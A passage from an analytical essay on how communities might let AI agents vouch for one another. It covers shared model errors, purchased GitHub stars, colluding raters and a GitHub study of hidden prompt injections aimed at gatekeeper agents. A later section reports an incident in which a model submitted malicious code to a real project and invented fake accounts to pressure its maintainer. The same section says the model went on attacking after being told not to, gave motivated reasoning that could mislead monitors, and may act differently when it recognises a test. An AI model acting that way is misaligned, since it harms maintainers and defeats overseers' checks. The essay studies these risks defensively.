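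Joy goes further and lets agents vouch for other agents. In *Joy*, jg-noncelogic writes that this would let a system accept an agent's request without waiting for a person, but warns that one compromised agent could then trigger code changes, database commands or payments. jg-noncelogic recommends human approval for publishing and payments, and vouches that expire quickly and can be revoked. The post also includes a suggested ten-minute test: revoke one vouching agent's key and see whether other systems still accept its vouches.

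Neither announcement names a project that relies on the system. Because so few projects had adopted Vouch, rosslazer chose a basic formula. The announcements are therefore better evidence of what people want to build than of how well automated vouching works.

### Three vouchers with one blind spot

As with PGP's introducers, requiring several vouches protects a community only if the vouchers make different mistakes. If three agents each wrongly pass a harmful newcomer with probability 0.1 and judge independently, all three pass it with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Now suppose that half the time they share one judgement, perhaps because they run on the same model and overlook the same things. The probability becomes

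0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505

which is about 50 times as high. In general, if *n* vouchers each err with probability *p*, and share one judgement in a fraction *c* of cases, all of them pass the harmful newcomer with probability

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ.

The number of vouchers appears only in the second term, so adding vouchers can never bring the total below *c* × *p*. With *p* = 0.1, the community admits this many of every 1,000 harmful newcomers:

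| Vouches required | Always independent | Shared judgement in 10% of cases | Shared judgement in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 19 | 55 |
| 3 | 1 | 10.9 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

In the last column, the second vouch does nearly all the good that extra vouches can do.

Language models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These results make independence a poor assumption, but the 60% can't be used as a value for *c*, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, and answering test questions differs from judging a contributor.

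Models can also be biased towards their own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) showed that models tended to score their own text higher than text that people considered equally good. The effect grew with a model's ability to recognise its own writing. The models tested are now old, and the experiments used summaries of news articles. If the tendency persists, a vouching agent would be most lenient towards newcomers that run on the same model.

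An attacker can exploit shared errors. If a gatekeeper runs on a publicly available model, an operator can privately test versions of an application on that model until one passes, which isn't possible with a human voucher. Even if each version has only a 10% chance of passing, 20 versions give the operator an 88% chance of finding one that works. The operator can then send it to every project that uses the same gatekeeper.

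Shared errors also harm honest newcomers. If twenty projects each wrongly reject 5% of them independently, practically nobody is rejected by all twenty. But if all twenty rely on one model, the same 5% may be rejected everywhere.

### Approval that people buy or swap

A score is only as reliable as the signals it counts, and some of those signals can be bought. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within short periods. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns, with a surge in activity in 2024. Merchants usually sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, while some users swap stars and some projects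 offer gifts for them.

A real user can behave in either of these ways, so the stars are only suspected fakes. But the method picked out 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that others had already confirmed. The six million suspected fakes are about 2% of the 326 million stars in the data, and they are spread very unevenly. One project that hid malware had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake.

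An attacker could exploit Vouchbook's formula by creating a project, buying stars for it and vouching for fifty accounts in its vouch file. chabad360 saw this risk and proposed a PageRank-like method that ranks users by the variety of projects that vouch for them. rosslazer liked the idea, though it would need trusted seeds to resist fake projects.

People seem to see through fake stars fairly soon. The study found that the stars attracted real attention for less than two months and later became a liability. But a program that reads only the number of stars gives the same credit until somebody removes the fake ones.

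Agents can also endorse one another without paying anybody, as coordinated reviewers did on a large scale in the ERC-8004 registries. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this a rating system can withstand. The researchers built Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use, and simulated several kinds of dishonest rater. Cairn's scores exposed groups whose members gave one another full marks and everybody else zero, but only while the groups were a minority. Agents that gave zero to everyone did little damage when they were few, but as they approached half of all raters, nearly every honest agent began to look dishonest.

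Assuming that most raters are honest is reasonable in a club where people know one another, but not where an operator can register another thousand raters for a few dollars.

Even when agents don't collude, their approval may carry little information. Chard and colleagues also had an AI model rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, the social network for agents. An agent's average rating had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.03) or its karma (0.02), the site's running measure of approval. Median karma was 117 for agents with poor ratings and 116 for those with good ratings. A second AI model's ratings largely agreed with the first's, with a correlation of 0.85, although two models can agree because they have similar biases. At the least, a gatekeeper that admitted agents based on karma would be selecting for something other than quality as these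 models rated it.

### Track records at machine speed

Genuine contributions can also make a trust score misleading. In February 2026 the security company Socket drew attention to Kai Gritun, an account belonging to an AI agent. Socket's *When Autonomous Agents Escape* reports that the agent got code merged into major JavaScript projects without disclosing its identity. According to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social, the account advertised paid help setting up OpenClaw agents. Socket suspected it of generating activity to look trustworthy, a tactic known as "reputation farming". The contributions were harmless and had passed human review.

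A wish to attract customers would explain all this, and the evidence does not show that anyone was planning an attack. But an attacker could build the same record in the same way and would get the same score from a system that scores merged work.

The speed matters because thresholds rely on human effort. Suppose a project automatically approves anyone with 20 merged pull requests, and maintainers merge one request in five. A person who sends two requests a week reaches the threshold in 50 weeks. An agent that sends ten a day reaches it in ten days. Both ask volunteers to review 100 requests, so the agent builds its reputation by using up reviewers' time at the projects where it practises.

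In *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, the Mycel Network, a group of 13 AI agents that earn standing by evaluating one another's work, describes a similar weakness it found in its own rules. An agent used to need only a seven-day probation and a few publications to gain as much say as the agents that had built the network. The network now lets agents work quickly but promotes them slowly. Full membership takes at least 14 days, the right to propose rule changes takes 30, and the right to propose infrastructure changes takes 60. A new agent also needs at least five publications, two of them cited by established agents. A person called the gardener verifies the agent's operator and decides on promotions.

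Waiting periods do little to stop an operator whose agents can wait in many communities at once. Mycel's post concedes that a patient adversary, like the one behind the xz backdoor, can outlast the thresholds, which leaves the gardener's judgement as the real defence. It also concedes that one gardener will become a bottleneck, and that nobody has tested the system with more than 13 agents.

### Text meant for the gatekeeper

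An agent that reads a newcomer's application or code is supposed to judge the text, but a language model may instead follow instructions contained in it. People who want to get past an automated gatekeeper can therefore put instructions to it in the text.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how often this happens on GitHub. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but that an AI agent would receive, then reviewed the candidates by hand. This left 2,281 cases of hidden text written for AI agents:

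| Purpose of the hidden text | Cases |
|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 |
| Restricting agents, identifying them or setting traps for them | 345 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 |

Attacks were therefore rare, at about one in every 3.3 million items, but well aimed. Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran, usually to sort incoming issues. Nine attackers had evidently studied the agent's configuration, since they referred to details of it.

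The count excludes visible persuasion, such as an introduction that flatters the gatekeeper or misdescribes a patch. It also reflects what attackers could gain at the time. Few projects let an agent decide whom to admit, and attempts would probably become more common if many did.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No attack succeeded when the researchers removed the hidden text before the model read it, so a project has a simple defence against this particular method. The small model's weakness still matters, because a project with thousands of applicants has good reason to choose a small, fast model to screen them.

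Text that projects write for their own agents creates a different risk. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Such a marker is in effect an unsigned vouch, and anyone who can comment can forge one. A PGP signature would prevent this.

The study also shows why a community should hesitate to automate denouncements. Before the manual review, the researchers' AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 were real. A program that denounced the author of each labelled item would have been wrong 97% of the time. Many of the false alarms were harmless text, and 101 were messages from projects to their own agents. The classifier also labelled the other 11 real attacks as something milder. It was only one step in a process that ended with human review, and a project that skips that review to save time should expect similar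 mistakes.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In October, AISI (2026) reported that the most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, which submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. A human maintainer refused it, and AISI's investigation found no real-world harm.

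AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. The setting was unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed.

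Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It arrived at the tactic of inventing accounts while pursuing its task. The accounts that pressed xz's maintainer to share control had served much the same purpose, but a human attacker was presumably in charge of them. A system that counted expressions of support would have counted the agent's invented accounts, unless it required every account to show who operated it.

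Even a correct answer to that question would have been misleading. The operator, AISI, was a reputable public body that meant the project no harm, and a voucher who investigated it would have found good reasons to approve. But a vouch for an operator covers only the operator's intentions and care, not what its agent may do when a task proves difficult.

A gatekeeper might therefore question the agent itself, but the follow-up research suggests this would help less than one might hope. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in a simulation and added facts to the agent's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four such facts, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16, it kept attacking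 in every run they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm.

An agent's explanation of its own conduct can be just as unreliable. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and gave reasons that did not support the claim. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They note that in a separate incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify it. A vouching agent that reads a candidate's reasoning could be misled by the same kind of argument, even though nobody wrote it to deceive.

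A trial lets a project observe an agent's behaviour instead of relying on promises. In 100 simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and four other models in 1% or fewer. Those four included newer Anthropic models, but these suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of its runs. The researchers could not establish whether the newer models behaved better in general or only when they recognised a test. As models get better at recognising tests, a staged trial becomes weaker evidence of what an agent will do once a project admits it.

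The incident also weakens the link between an account and an agent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An account's record can apparently pass from one agent to another without any person deciding to sell or hand it over.

### Repairs and the evidence for them

Most of the proposed repairs adapt methods that communities already use with people. Few have evidence from systems in which agents do the vouching.

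| Repair | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Trust starts from people the community has chosen | Used on human accounts at Tuenti; Mycel has a human gate for 13 agents |
| A limit on vouches per operator | A proposal that depends on reliable operator binding |
| Each vouch cites work the voucher inspected | Tangled and Cairn attach evidence, with no measured effect on admission |
| Vouches expire | Simulations of Cairn |
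| Random audits | Simulations of Cairn that assigned tasks at random |
| Judges that run on unlike models | Measurements of shared errors, but not of admission |

Human seeds address the problem of the dishonest majority, as they do in Advogato and SybilRank, but they require people's time. If 10,000 agents each need three promotions, and a person spends ten minutes on each promotion, the decisions take 5,000 hours. A community can let agents handle routine cases and reserve human review for promotions that grant real power, such as the right to merge code. Mycel has a similar arrangement, but it is too small to show whether this scales.

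A limit per operator also contains mistakes. If an operator's agents may together vouch for five newcomers a week, a compromised agent can admit at most five before a weekly review catches it. Without a limit, it could admit thousands in an afternoon. Accounts with no confirmed operator must not be allowed to vouch, or an agent could get around the limit by inventing supporters.

Tying a vouch to inspected work suits agents better than people. Few volunteers would write a report each time they vouch for somebody, but for a few cents an agent can list the changes it read, the tests it ran and the faults it found. Cairn asks raters to give direct use of a tool full weight and inspection alone half weight. When Cairn summarises a record, software rejects any summary that cites a nonexistent rating. This catches invented evidence, but a real citation doesn't prove that the voucher judged the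 work well. The citation is useful mainly because it lets somebody else repeat the inspection.

The gatekeeper also has to find the stored evidence. Cairn lets an agent describe a task and search for suitable tools. In tests on 894 past tasks, the search ranked the tool the agent had used in the top five 65% of the time. For tools with mostly negative reports, the figure fell to 34%. A gatekeeper that searches for a newcomer and sees no warnings shouldn't conclude that none exist.

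The clearest rule covers how ratings expire. In Cairn, a rating loses half its weight every three days. The system calculates its confidence in an agent's score as *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the total remaining weight of the agent's ratings, and moves the score towards a neutral 0.5 when confidence is low. An agent with ten fresh perfect ratings scores 0.82. After nine days without new ratings, each rating has an eighth of its original weight, so *n* is 1.25, confidence is 0.29 and the score is 0.56. Cairn then stops recommending the agent, because its default minimum confidence is 0.3.

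Expiry limits how long an operator can benefit from an old reputation or sell it. In the simulations, Cairn detected 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad, but only because their bad results became visible. A backdoor that nobody notices produces no bad ratings. Expiry also clears the records of agents that the system has caught. In the simulations, these agents received work again, failed again and had to be caught again. Such repeated failures may be tolerable from an unreliable data service but not from a saboteur.

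A half-life this short would poorly suit a community of humans and agents. A volunteer with ten perfect ratings who took a two-week holiday would return with a confidence of 0.12, close to a stranger's, while an agent can earn new ratings every day. A community that wants to keep its human members would need to let vouches last for months and accept that a purchased reputation would last as long.

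Cairn's simulations also bear on any strict entry rule, because excluding agents below a threshold made bad ones harder to identify. Chard and colleagues assigned work in three ways and measured how well the system identified agents that always gave wrong answers, using the F1 score, which equals 1 if the system flags every such agent and no others. The score was 1.00 with random assignment, 0.94 when better-rated agents got more work, and 0.07 when only agents above a fixed threshold got work. Rejected agents received no further tasks, so the system never gathered enough evidence to tell the bad ones from the unknown ones.

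The threshold may still have prevented harm, because it kept work away from bad agents along with unknown ones. But a community that relies on a threshold alone cannot learn whether its rejections were right. To find out, it could have people review a small random sample of them.

The same applies to what the gatekeeper lets in. Suppose an agent has issued 200 vouches, 10 of them for harmful newcomers. A person who checks 10 vouches at random, and recognises every harmful newcomer among them, has a 41% chance of finding at least one. Checking 50 raises the chance to 95%. These checks should cover real contributions, since a model may recognise a staged test and behave differently.

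Using different models as judges would reduce shared errors, but probably by less than their different names suggest. In the earlier example with three vouchers, lowering the share of common judgements from 50% to 10% would cut the number of harmful newcomers admitted from 50.5 to 10.9 per 1,000. It is doubtful that changing suppliers would achieve that reduction. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models from Anthropic and OpenAI whether the maintainer was real, every model they included gave some invalid reasons, and all the invalid reasons they identified favoured the same wrong answer.

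A community may gain more by combining different kinds of check. Persuasive text doesn't change whether a build succeeds, and a maintainer who has worked with the operator knows things that aren't in the record a model reads. Each of these checks can be wrong, but they are less likely than similar checks to be wrong about the same newcomer.
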